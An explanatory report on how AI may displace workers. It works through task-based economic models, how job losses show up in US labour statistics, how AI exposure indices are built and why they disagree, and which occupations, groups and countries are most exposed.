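# AI and jobs: which workers are exposed, how fast displacement could proceed, and whether large-scale income support would be needed

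## Tasks, jobs and what counts as displacement

Labour economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) ask which jobs consist largely of work that AI can do, whether employers already hire fewer people for those jobs, how quickly losses could spread, and whether the income AI generates goes to workers or to the owners of the machines. Most of the data come from the United States, and the findings may not apply elsewhere because employment law and safety nets differ.

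Much of the public interest in the subject comes from one argument: AI could leave so many people without adequate earnings that governments would need to provide income support on a large scale. Income support means public payments that replace or supplement earnings, from unemployment insurance to a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, employed or not). The argument has five premises:

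1. AI can do much of the work in many jobs.
2. Employers will use it in place of people.
3. Growing demand and new tasks will not absorb the people displaced.
4. The change will happen faster than workers can move to other jobs.
5. Existing support will not suffice.

Economists who take the argument seriously tend to make it conditional. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, write that if AI greatly raises output while displacing work, the ways people receive resources may need to change. They mention retraining, new forms of insurance and income support as options. If AI's effects stay modest, existing institutions need little adjustment.

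A very fast transition could require large, temporary payments even if all displaced workers eventually find other work. If they never do, a slow transition would only delay the need for payments.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A paralegal searches case law, drafts letters, files documents, phones clients and sometimes calms them down. Software might search case law well but calm clients badly, so the question of whether AI can do a paralegal's job has no useful yes-or-no answer. Economists instead break the job into tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Korinek and colleagues also distinguish a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as one contract review. AI can take over some instances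 while people keep doing the rest.

The approach goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who wanted to know why demand for educated workers rose as computers spread. They looked at work as "a series of tasks to be performed" and concluded that computers could do the routine ones, meaning tasks that a machine can carry out by following explicit rules, such as bookkeeping calculations or monitoring the temperature of a steel line. Computers replaced people in that work, but they also made people more productive at nonroutine work, such as solving new problems or persuading a client, because cheap calculation and quick searches help with it.

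To test this, they combined US government descriptions of what each occupation involves with census and survey data on who held which job from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. Almost half of the shift's estimated effect on demand for educated workers came from changes in the tasks people did within occupations that kept the same name, such as secretary.

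The distinction between routine and nonroutine work is now a weaker guide to what computers can do. In 2003, the tasks considered beyond them included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, because nobody could write down the rules for either. Machines that learn from examples don't need written rules. Researchers still use the method behind the distinction, which is to list a job's tasks, ask which of them the technology can do, and see what happens to the rest of the job. Exposure indices apply this method to AI by scoring occupations on the share of their tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up.

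In this report, automation means using AI to do a task in a worker's place, and complementary use means using it to help a worker who still does the task. Many sources call complementary use augmentation.

### Three forces

A machine that takes over a task removes work, but new tasks for people can also appear. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) modelled an economy in which both happen. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) used the framework to interpret seven decades of US data. The framework has three parts, which are easier to see in a fictitious occupation than in the equations.

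Suppose a city's letting agencies employ 1,000 tenancy clerks, who spend 40 percent of their time checking applicants' documents and the rest showing flats, writing leases and settling disputes. The agencies then buy software that checks the documents.

If the number of tenancies stays the same, the software displaces the work of 400 clerks and leaves enough work for the other 600.

*Output rises as costs fall.* Each tenancy now costs less to arrange, so the agencies cut their fees. Landlords who used to find their own tenants sign up, and the number of tenancies the agencies arrange rises by, say, a quarter. Every extra tenancy still needs someone to show the flat and write the lease, so the agencies need 750 clerks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. It also raises demand for workers in other occupations, since landlords who pay lower fees have more money to spend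 on plumbers and restaurants.

The software also creates new tasks. Because it rejects some honest applicants and passes some forgeries, another 100 people are needed to hear appeals and investigate suspicious papers. This brings the total to 850, a net loss of 150 jobs in the occupation.

If tenancies had risen by half instead, the agencies would need 900 clerks plus the 100 on new tasks, and the occupation would not have shrunk. The result therefore depends heavily on how far purchases rise when a price falls (the demand elasticity).

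The size of the saving matters too, and a smaller saving can mean fewer jobs. Suppose the software costs almost as much as the clerks did. The agencies still give it 40 percent of the work, but fees barely fall, so tenancies rise by only 2 percent and the total comes to about 712. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue on these grounds that "brilliant" technologies threaten employment less than "so-so" ones, which are just good enough to replace people but not to make anything much cheaper. Their example of a so-so technology is automated customer service.

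The formal version replaces the clerks with a line of tasks running from N − 1 to N. Machines do every task below a threshold I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, the labour share (the part of income paid to workers and not to owners of capital) is N − I. Total pay then follows from an identity:

wage bill = value added × labour share

If N = 1 and I = 0.4, workers receive 60 percent of income, so an output of 100 gives a wage bill of 60. If automation then raises I to 0.5, the labour share falls to 50 percent, and output has to rise to 120 to bring the wage bill back to 60. If new tasks also raise N to 1.05, the labour share recovers to 55 percent, and output of about 109 is enough. In this framework, automation on its own always lowers the labour share, but whether it lowers total pay depends on how much output grows.

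Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how displacement and new tasks changed the demand for labour in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced demand by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. Growth in the wage bill per person slowed from 2.5 to 1.33 percent a year between the two periods, partly because of this change and partly because productivity grew more slowly.

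These estimates are inferred from changes in each industry's labour share, not from counts of machines or job titles. The method subtracts what changes in wages and capital costs can explain, then treats a negative remainder as automation and a positive one as new tasks. This assumes competitive markets. If a few firms gained the power to raise prices and keep the profits, the labour share would fall and the fall would be wrongly counted as automation. Still, the two periods differ enough to undermine the assumption that enough new work always appears. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 allow for different outcomes, with new tasks replacing half of the automated ones in the mildest scenario, a quarter in the middle one, and none in the most extreme.

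### The forms a loss can take

The letting agencies now have 150 more clerks than they need. What happens next determines whether anyone outside the agencies will notice.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's agency for labour data, counts layoffs in a monthly survey of employers and asks households about lost jobs every two years. The household survey defines displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports 7.4 million displaced workers between 2023 and 2025, up from 6.3 million in the 2021–23 survey period. A clerk replaced by software would probably be counted under abolished positions, along with people whose jobs were cut because of a merger or a smaller budget. Because the categories don't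 separate out job losses caused by AI, they can't show whether it contributed to the increase.

Or the agencies could wait for clerks to leave and not replace them. The official figures would not count these empty posts as vacancies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* counts a job opening only if there is a specific position with work available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. An employer that has decided to do without a post isn't recruiting for it. The clerk who left is recorded as a quit. The 22-year-old who would have taken the post has lost no job, so the survey of displaced workers doesn't count that person either.

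Korinek and colleagues assume this order of events in their model. Employers first leave surplus posts empty as people quit, and lay off workers only if quits don't cover the cut. In normal times, 0.63 percent of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs quit each month in the model. At that rate, the agencies could shed 150 of their 1,000 clerks in a little over two years without dismissing anyone. It could take longer, because people hold on to their jobs when prospects are poor, or less time, because the model leaves out moves straight from one employer to another. Either way, a substantial contraction could happen without any layoffs. It would show up as fewer hires and as an employment shortfall, the gap between a group's actual employment and what it would be if it had grown at the same rate as a comparison group's.

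Job openings alone are a poor substitute for those measures because they can rise without an increase in hiring. In October 2026 the openings rate rose to 4.6 percent while the hiring rate held steady. Finance and professional services led the rise in openings, and *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes both fields as vulnerable to AI.

Shorter hours are a third possibility. The closest official measure counts people who work part-time but want full-time work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Involuntary part-time employment rose...* (2026), counted 4.8 million such people in October, 339,000 more than in September. Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) reported that the number fell by 8 percent a month later, or roughly 380,000 people. That drop was larger than the October rise, so a single month's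 change is weak evidence of a trend. The measure also misses a clerk whose week shrinks from 45 hours to 38, since that clerk still works full-time. Freelancers' losses are even harder to track. The employer survey leaves out the unincorporated self-employed, so its layoff figures don't include a translator who loses half of her commissions.

Finally, everyone might keep their job but earn less. This is not displacement in the strict sense of lost work, but the same fall in demand for labour can cause it. The wage-bill identity gives the total loss but not how it divides between jobs and pay. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, more people lose their jobs when employers are slow to cut pay. The same paper cites work by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson in which technology that standardises tasks lowers wages without lowering employment.

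Such a loss would show up in an occupation's pay relative to pay in other occupations, but not in the national average. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US hourly wages rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7 percent. The average worker's pay therefore bought less than a year earlier, for reasons that may be unrelated to AI.

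### One occupation, total employment and one person's earnings

An occupation can shrink without any fall in total employment. Monthly turnover in the US labour market is usually large enough to hide losses in almost any single occupation. In October 2026, employers made 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million people left or lost jobs, according to official figures in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). At that rate, an occupation that lost 100,000 jobs over a year would account for less than 0.2 percent of all departures that year.

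Farming is the classic case. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, the labour share in American agriculture, then a third of the economy, fell from 33 to 17 percent. Total demand for labour still rose, because activity moved into industry, which used more labour for each dollar of output, and new factory and clerical work raised industry's own labour share from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who describe this history, find no offset of comparable strength in the US data after 1987. The farm example shows that an economy can absorb a large loss of labour demand in one sector, but not that it will do so automatically.

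The unemployment rate is an unreliable check on total employment because it counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. In November 2026, US payrolls fell by 6,000, but unemployment also fell, to 4.0 percent, as about 178,000 people left the labour force. Rainey says unemployment declined "for the wrong reason". Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks the labour force is probably not shrinking yet and attributes the payroll figure to monthly noise. He also reports that the share of people of prime working age with a job was unchanged at 80.7 percent. That share is the better measure of whether AI is reducing employment overall, because it also covers people who have stopped looking for work.

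The national total doesn't measure how much losing a job harms each worker. Someone who spends four months out of work and then returns at the old salary has a temporary loss, which unemployment insurance is meant for. A worker whose salary falls permanently from $60,000 to $40,000 loses far more over a working life, even if they are unemployed for only a few weeks.

Both outcomes are common among Americans who lose jobs they had held for at least three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 66.1 percent of those displaced between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026, while 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labour force. Among those who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, only about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. The survey interviews people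 once, anywhere from a month to three years after they lost their job, so it cannot distinguish a slow recovery from a permanent loss. The model of Korinek and colleagues cannot do so either, because in it a displaced worker who finds a job in another group of occupations earns that group's full wage from the first day.

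## What an exposure score measures

The argument for large-scale income support starts from the premise that AI can do much of the work in many jobs. Most of the evidence for that premise consists of exposure scores, which researchers usually build by taking a list of an occupation's tasks, rating each one, and averaging the ratings.

The lists come from O\*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. The most widely used scores, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), are based on a version with 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. The entries are short and concrete. For example, a gambling cage worker cashes cheques, and a kindergarten teacher gets parent volunteers to join in children's play. Because O\*NET describes American jobs, researchers elsewhere have to match it to their own country's list of occupations. *AI Exposure Scores*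 (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish study that could use only the occupations with a clean match.

### Rating occupations or rating jobs

The best-known estimate in this field is based on judgments about whole occupations rather than tasks. In *The Future of Employment* (2017), which had circulated since 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Steele and Cruz (2026) describe the method in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. Frey and Osborne marked each of 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to relate those labels to nine O\*NET measures of work that was hard to automate, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity, and to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They counted every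 job in an occupation with a probability above 70 percent as high-risk.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn started from the same probabilities in 2016 and arrived at about 9 percent. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, so two people with the same job title could get different probabilities.

Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers have an average automation probability of 72 percent, which is above the high-risk threshold. If the occupation gets a single rating, all 1,000 count as high risk. But suppose 600 of them spend part of the week advising clients, which lowers their probability to 64 percent, while the other 400 are at 84 percent. The average is still 72 percent, but rating workers individually puts only 400 above the threshold. Individual ratings can also raise the total, because an occupation that averages 65 percent may include some high-risk workers.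 In a 2017 paper, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn applied both methods to the same US data, and the high-risk share fell from 38 percent with occupation ratings to 9 percent with individual ratings. It fell because Frey and Osborne's occupations clustered near the extremes, while most individual workers reported a mix of tasks that put them somewhere in between.

The lower figure is only weakly reassuring because it excludes everyone with a probability of 65 percent and relies on the same 70 judgments, which were made before software could write an essay.

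Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans rated abilities instead of jobs or tasks. For their 2021 index, they asked 2,000 people online whether ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, could be used for each of 52 human abilities. They then weighted the answers by how much each occupation relies on each ability. The scores are scaled to average zero, so they can rank lawyers above roofers but can't measure the share of either job that AI could do.

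### The 2023 rubric

Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked a narrower question about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Could a worker with access to an LLM finish the task in half the time or less, at the same quality? "Same quality" means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task goes into one of three classes:

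- **No exposure (E0):** an LLM saves little or no time, or makes the output worse.
- **Direct exposure (E1):** an LLM on its own, in a chat window, cuts the time by at least half.
- **Exposure with added software (E2):** an LLM alone isn't enough, but software that someone could build on top of it would cut the time by at least half. Tasks that depend on image tools count here too.

An occupation then gets three scores, which differ only in how much credit they give to the tasks that need software. With E1 and E2 standing for the share of tasks in each class:

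α = E1
β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
ζ = E1 + E2

An insurance clerk might have ten equally weighted tasks. Three are writing tasks, such as drafting letters to customers, and a chatbot halves the time they take. Four, such as checking a claim against the customer's policy, would need software that connects the LLM to the insurer's records. The last three, which include inspecting a flooded kitchen, are unexposed. The clerk's α is 0.3, β is 0.5 and ζ is 0.7.

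If all ten of the clerk's tasks took equally long and AI exactly halved the time for the seven exposed ones, the clerk would save 35 percent of the week, so a β of 0.5 does not mean that AI could do half of the job. An occupation with ten tasks would also have a β of 0.5 if a chatbot could speed up five of them today and none of the others, or if speeding up any of the ten would require software that nobody has written.

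Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. About 15 percent of all tasks were directly exposed, and between 47 and 56 percent were exposed when exposure through added software was counted in full. (This 47 percent is a share of tasks and is unrelated to Frey and Osborne's figure.) The estimates vary greatly with the score used. By the human ratings, 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed under α, and 49 percent had half or more exposed under ζ.

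These figures come from two sets of ratings, one by people who knew LLMs well and one by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The two sets agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 81 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent expected by chance, because each marked only about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings of direct exposure was only 0.22. For β it was 0.59, and averaging across an occupation's tasks cancels out some of the remaining disagreement.

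The rubric does not distinguish between AI helping a worker and replacing one. GPT-4 separately rated how much of each task an LLM could do by itself, but Steele and Cruz report that those ratings correlate at about 0.94 with β. Either the tasks that AI speeds up are nearly always ones it could take over, or a language model reading one-line task descriptions can't distinguish the two kinds of task. The second explanation seems more likely, since those descriptions leave out who checks the work and who is responsible for it. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if jobs don't break down into separate tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

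### Old ratings and new models

These ratings describe what LLMs could do in early 2023, yet economists were still using them in 2026. Some of the software that the E2 tasks needed now exists, and current AI agents can operate a web browser or a spreadsheet without it. The 2023 α is therefore probably too low for much office work. Other 2023 ratings could be too high, because the raters also gave credit for software that nobody had built and that may never work well.

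Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models re-rate the O\*NET tasks that GPT-4 rated in 2023. Their rubric assumed an agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs. Before rating a task, each model received recent news and research passages about it and had to work out which part takes the most time. Six of the seven found more direct exposure than GPT-4, which had rated 13.5 percent of tasks as directly exposed. But GPT-4 had put another 41.4 percent of tasks in the classes that need added software or image tools, and the new raters put only 12 to 24 percent there. Paralegals' scores rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters' fell from 0.96 to 0.21 in the version of the index that the researchers also fitted to usage data. The seven raters were fairly small models judging what larger ones can do, which may have made their ratings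 conservative.

No update of this kind measures exposure to machines in general. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found that exposure to robots correlates negatively with exposure to language models across 332 occupations. A roofer's low score is therefore evidence only about exposure to chatbots and AI agents.

### Scores built from usage

AI companies have a different kind of evidence, which is what people ask their models to do. Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of datasets on the use of its model Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026) explain in *Who Uses AI?* that a classifier assigns each conversation to the O\*NET task whose description is closest to it. The index also separates automation, where users hand Claude a whole task or step in only to make small corrections, from complementary use, where they ask it to check a draft, explain something or work through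 successive versions. According to Steele and Cruz, automation made up about 40 percent of conversations in Claude's consumer app in August 2025, and 70 percent of requests through the channel businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, combined these records with the 2023 ratings to produce observed exposure. A task counts only if its β is at least 0.5 and the data contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for it. Its score is then

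0.5 + 0.5 × (share of use that is automation)

and the occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

Suppose four of the insurance clerk's seven exposed tasks pass the threshold. People hand two of them over to Claude entirely (1 point each), use it equally for automation and as a helper on the third (0.75), and use it only as a helper on the fourth (0.5). The total is 3.25 points out of 10, so observed exposure is about 0.33, compared with a β of 0.5.

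Observed exposure in computer and mathematical occupations was 33 percent, whereas the 2023 ratings implied that LLMs could speed up 94 percent of the work. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations with a score of zero.

Part of the gap between 33 and 94 comes from the formula, not from potential that employers haven't yet used. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation, but only as a helper, the score would be only 50 percent. Work done with other companies' models doesn't count. The formula can also overstate how far AI has spread, because a task counts as covered once there are 100 uses of Claude for it anywhere, even if most people in the occupation have never tried it. The usage data come from August and November 2025 and are more than a year old.

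Usage data give the 2023 ratings some support. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97 percent of observed use fell on tasks the ratings had classed as feasible. But those classes contain more than half of all tasks, and within them the ratings are close to useless for predicting where people use Claude. Mouchel and colleagues paired feasible tasks that had recorded use with feasible tasks that had none. The task with use had the higher rating in about 54 percent of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

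Microsoft researchers built a comparable score from about 200,000 conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant, in September 2024. They matched conversations to broad work activities instead of narrow tasks. Their score also accounts for how often Copilot succeeded and whether it handled at least a moderate part of the activity.

### The official categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined several of these measures in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Three of its five sources estimate what AI could do: Felten, Raj and Seamans; Eloundou and colleagues; and a study by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two are the Anthropic and Microsoft usage measures. The bureau converted each source's scores to percentile ranks, then calculated each occupation's median rank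 separately for the three estimates and the two usage measures. A clustering algorithm grouped the occupations by these two medians.

The bureau warns that a category is not a forecast of employment or wages, a probability that employers will adopt AI, or an estimate of how many workers AI will replace. It also cautions that jobs in the "very high" category may not decline and that jobs in the "low" category are not necessarily safe. The categories don't separate uses of AI that automate work from uses that complement workers, and the theoretical sources describe AI only up to mid-2023.

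The categories are also purely relative. If every occupation's score doubled, none would change category, so the categories can help a student compare two careers but can't show how much of the economy AI could affect. The five sources are also not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the 2023 rubric with a different OpenAI model, and Anthropic's measure doesn't count any task that the rubric rated unexposed. If the rubric is wrong about a task, three of the five sources may repeat the mistake.

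### How far the scores agree

Steele and Cruz compared seven indices, including one of their own, and found that they rank jobs differently. Genetic counsellors rank highest in the index of Felten, Raj and Seamans, and telemarketers rank highest in Frey and Osborne's. Michael Webb's index, which matches the wording of AI patents to task descriptions, puts wastewater treatment operators first. The two indices of what generative AI could do, one by Felten and colleagues and one by Eloundou and colleagues, agree much more closely, even though one rates abilities and the other rates tasks. Some of the disagreement is to be expected because the older indices measured different technologies.

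Anyone who treats a single exposure index as a measure of risk may be misled. Lund and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Morgan Frank and colleagues, which found that no single score predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of several scores did better and accounted for about 30 percent of the variation between occupations.

The same rubric gives different exposure scores depending on which AI model applies it. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models apply the 2023 rubric to identical tasks and found a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* puts the range at 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks across four models, including the original GPT-4. The share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3 to 51 percent.

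Some of this could be real progress, with newer models correctly rating AI as more capable. But the newer models' ratings also differ from one another. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5, a Google model of the same generation, ranked them much lower. Lund and colleagues report that ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, where a list of separate tasks captures the least of what people do.

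The choice of rater affects jobs' exposure scores more than their ranking. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on which AI model rated them, so the study relies on each job's percentile rank instead. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), the choice of rater also changed the level of the scores, but not their broad relationship with other exposure measures.

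Even with one fixed set of ratings, the count of exposed workers depends on how much credit a task gets for needing added software. Eloundou and colleagues chose 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 for other choices:

| Credit for tasks that need software or image tools | GPT-4's 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | Seven models' 2026 ratings (millions of workers) |
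|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 ratings, the total ranges from about 4 percent of workers to 57 percent, depending on how much credit the index gives to software that doesn't exist yet. The task ratings themselves stay the same. Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle how much credit is right, because it depends on what the index is for. Someone asking what AI can do this year should give such software little credit, while someone planning for the next decade should give it more.

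The result also depends on the information and instructions the raters receive. The same seven models put 39.0 million workers above the line when given the news passages, workplace details and instructions to look for the slowest part of each task, but 69.0 million without them.

Exposure scores are reasonably good evidence that LLMs reach office work before manual work, but poor evidence for any particular estimate of how many workers AI could affect. This limits their use in the argument about income support, which depends on that number as well as on which jobs are affected first.

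### Whose conversations count

Usage data don't depend on AI rating itself, but Claude's users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of US employment but 32 percent of conversations in Claude's consumer app and 52 percent of its business traffic. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

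To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut divided each occupation's score by its over- or under-representation on the platform. For computer occupations in the consumer app, the divisor is 32 ÷ 3.4, or about nine. Before the correction, the most exposed occupations included statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterwards, statistical assistants dropped 340 places, and the most exposed occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

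The corrected ranking is also imperfect. Dividing by a very small number raises scores most for the occupations with the least evidence, and it doesn't correct for which of their tasks people choose to bring to Claude. The 100-use threshold in observed exposure also limits the bias in one direction, because it treats a task with a million uses the same as a task with 100. But it doesn't correct for low use of a task whose workers rarely use Claude.

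Sorting conversations into tasks introduces another distortion. Yin and Ogut cite work by Alexander Bick and colleagues, who found that over 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that appears only in occupations employing 1.6 percent of workers. Many people in other occupations edit documents too, but O\*NET doesn't list editing among their tasks.

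These biases carry over into research on employment. Yin and Ogut ran the same regression on US census data with ten versions of a usage-based score, varying only the score. The estimated effect of exposure on employment after 2022 was negative in all ten, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. When they built the score separately for each channel, the consumer app gave negative estimates and the business channel gave positive but statistically insignificant ones. Reweighting to match the workforce shrank the estimates by 42 to 93 percent. An employment study that relies on one company's usage data therefore needs to be checked against another source before anyone relies much on the size of its result.

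### The record of an earlier score

Economists have tried to identify vulnerable jobs from what the work involves before. In the 2000s, Alan Blinder of Princeton University and others scored US occupations by how easily employers could move the work abroad. They classed roughly a quarter of jobs as vulnerable. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

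The scores may well have been right about which work could move. An employer can keep a job at home even if it could be done from another country, because managing people at a distance is expensive or because customers want someone local. Jobs that did lose some work abroad could still grow if demand for what they produced grew faster. Both possibilities apply to AI, but the precedent is less comforting because the kinds of work that people could do from abroad changed fairly slowly over that decade, while the list of tasks that AI can do has grown every year since 2023.

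## Which workers are most exposed

Language models affect office work before manual work, so some groups of workers are much more exposed than others. Exposure is concentrated by occupation if a small set of occupations contains most of the heavily exposed workers. It is concentrated by type of worker if exposed workers differ sharply from others in sex, age, education or pay. It is concentrated by place if exposed jobs make up a much larger share of employment in some countries or regions than in others. Concentration matters for income support because a government can more easily aim help at a few occupations or one region than at the whole workforce.

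### By occupation

Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure in the United States, after computer programmers. Anthropic sees a growing amount of customer service work in the requests that businesses' software sends to Claude. Data entry keyers, who copy information from documents into computers, score 67 percent. Bartenders, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics score zero.

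The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, bases its AI exposure index on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations rather than on American job descriptions. The index combines ratings from 1,640 workers with expert reviews and AI modelling (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026, *Disruption without Dividend?*). An occupation reaches the top category only if its tasks score high on average and their scores differ little from one another. Clerical jobs dominate that category, while software developers and accountants are one category lower.

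Workers who are more exposed to generative AI sometimes use it less. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), which covers the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, reports that workers in technology and other knowledge-intensive occupations use generative AI most. Many clerical workers use it little, even though AI could do more of their work than of a software developer's.

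The American result for data entry keyers can still be consistent with this, because observed exposure counts uses of Claude rather than the number of people using it. A few companies that automate data entry can raise the score for every data entry keyer in the country, including those who have never used a chatbot.

Individual occupations' exposure also varies widely between indices. Mouchel and colleagues' index puts court reporters much lower than the 2023 ratings do, and paralegals higher. In medical offices, authorising drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies has the highest possible theoretical rating, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result could each explain such a gap. The gap could close quickly if the obstacle is software, but a legal requirement for a human signature could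 last much longer.

Many workers have some exposure to AI, but a much smaller share are heavily exposed. By the 2023 ratings, most US workers have at least a few exposed tasks. In Southeast Asia, 22.9 percent of workers, or nearly 80 million people, are in one of the ILO's four exposed categories, but only 3.3 percent of workers are in the highest. About 67 percent are in occupations with no identified exposure.

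### By type of worker

Massenkoff and McCrory, who developed Anthropic's measure, compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with the 30 percent who had no observed exposure. They used survey data from August to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so AI had not yet changed who held these jobs. The most exposed workers were older on average and earned 47 percent more than the unexposed. Women's share of the most exposed group was 16 percentage points higher than their share of the unexposed group. White workers' share was 11 points higher, and Asian workers' share was nearly double. Graduate degrees were also more common among the most exposed (17.4 percent, compared with 4.5 percent).

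The gaps are wide partly because the comparison leaves out the 45 percent of workers in the middle. The most exposed quarter earn 47 percent more than workers with no observed exposure, a group that includes cooks and dishwashers and earns much less than the average worker. The most exposed quarter includes both financial analysts and data entry keyers, so its average pay is a poor guide to how well its lower-paid members could cope with losing a job.

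Pay rises with exposure only up to a point. In Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Viet Nam, the ILO found the highest hourly earnings in the second-highest exposure category, which includes software developers, accountants and financial advisers. Workers in the top category, who are mostly clerical, earned less.

Earlier automation affected a different mix of workers. Gmyrek and colleagues note that since the Second World War it has tended to replace routine, middle-skilled work. This includes automation by factory robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. In earlier industrial revolutions, however, factories often replaced skilled artisans with less skilled workers. Clerks have now faced both earlier automation and AI, since computers took over routine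 calculation and record-keeping decades before language models could draft letters.

Women also tend to be more exposed than men outside the United States. ILO researchers found this in 88 percent of the countries they analysed, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led initiative on digital trade. The ILO also found that 29 percent of female-dominated occupations are exposed, compared with 16 percent of male-dominated ones. In the most exposed categories, the shares are 16 percent and 3 percent. Clerical and administrative work accounts for much of the difference.

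Early evidence suggests that men and women are also faring differently within exposed occupations. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, compares US employment in 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026. At an exposure score of 3.5 on Pew's scale, estimated employment growth was 17.8 percent for men and 0.5 percent for women. Workers without a bachelor's degree account for most of the gap. AI may not be the cause, because the comparison spans the pandemic and begins several years before ChatGPT's release.

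Exposure to language models varies less by age than by sex and education. Across Southeast Asia, workers aged 15 to 24 are about as likely as older ones to be in the highest exposure category. The largest differences are in Indonesia, where 4.0 percent of young workers and 3.2 percent of older ones are in that category, and in the Philippines, where the shares are 4.6 and 3.9 percent. Job losses could still fall more heavily on the young if employers cut hiring first.

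### By place

A larger share of jobs is exposed in richer countries because more people there work in offices. Gmyrek and colleagues, who studied 135 countries, estimate that about 32 percent of employment is exposed in high-income countries and 15 percent in low-income ones. The ILO's global model puts those shares at 34 and 11 percent. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 staff study gives higher estimates in the same order, with about 60 percent of jobs exposed in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. The IMF counted every occupation above the median on the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans as exposed. A stricter cut-off would have produced lower percentages, so the order of the countries is more informative than the percentages.

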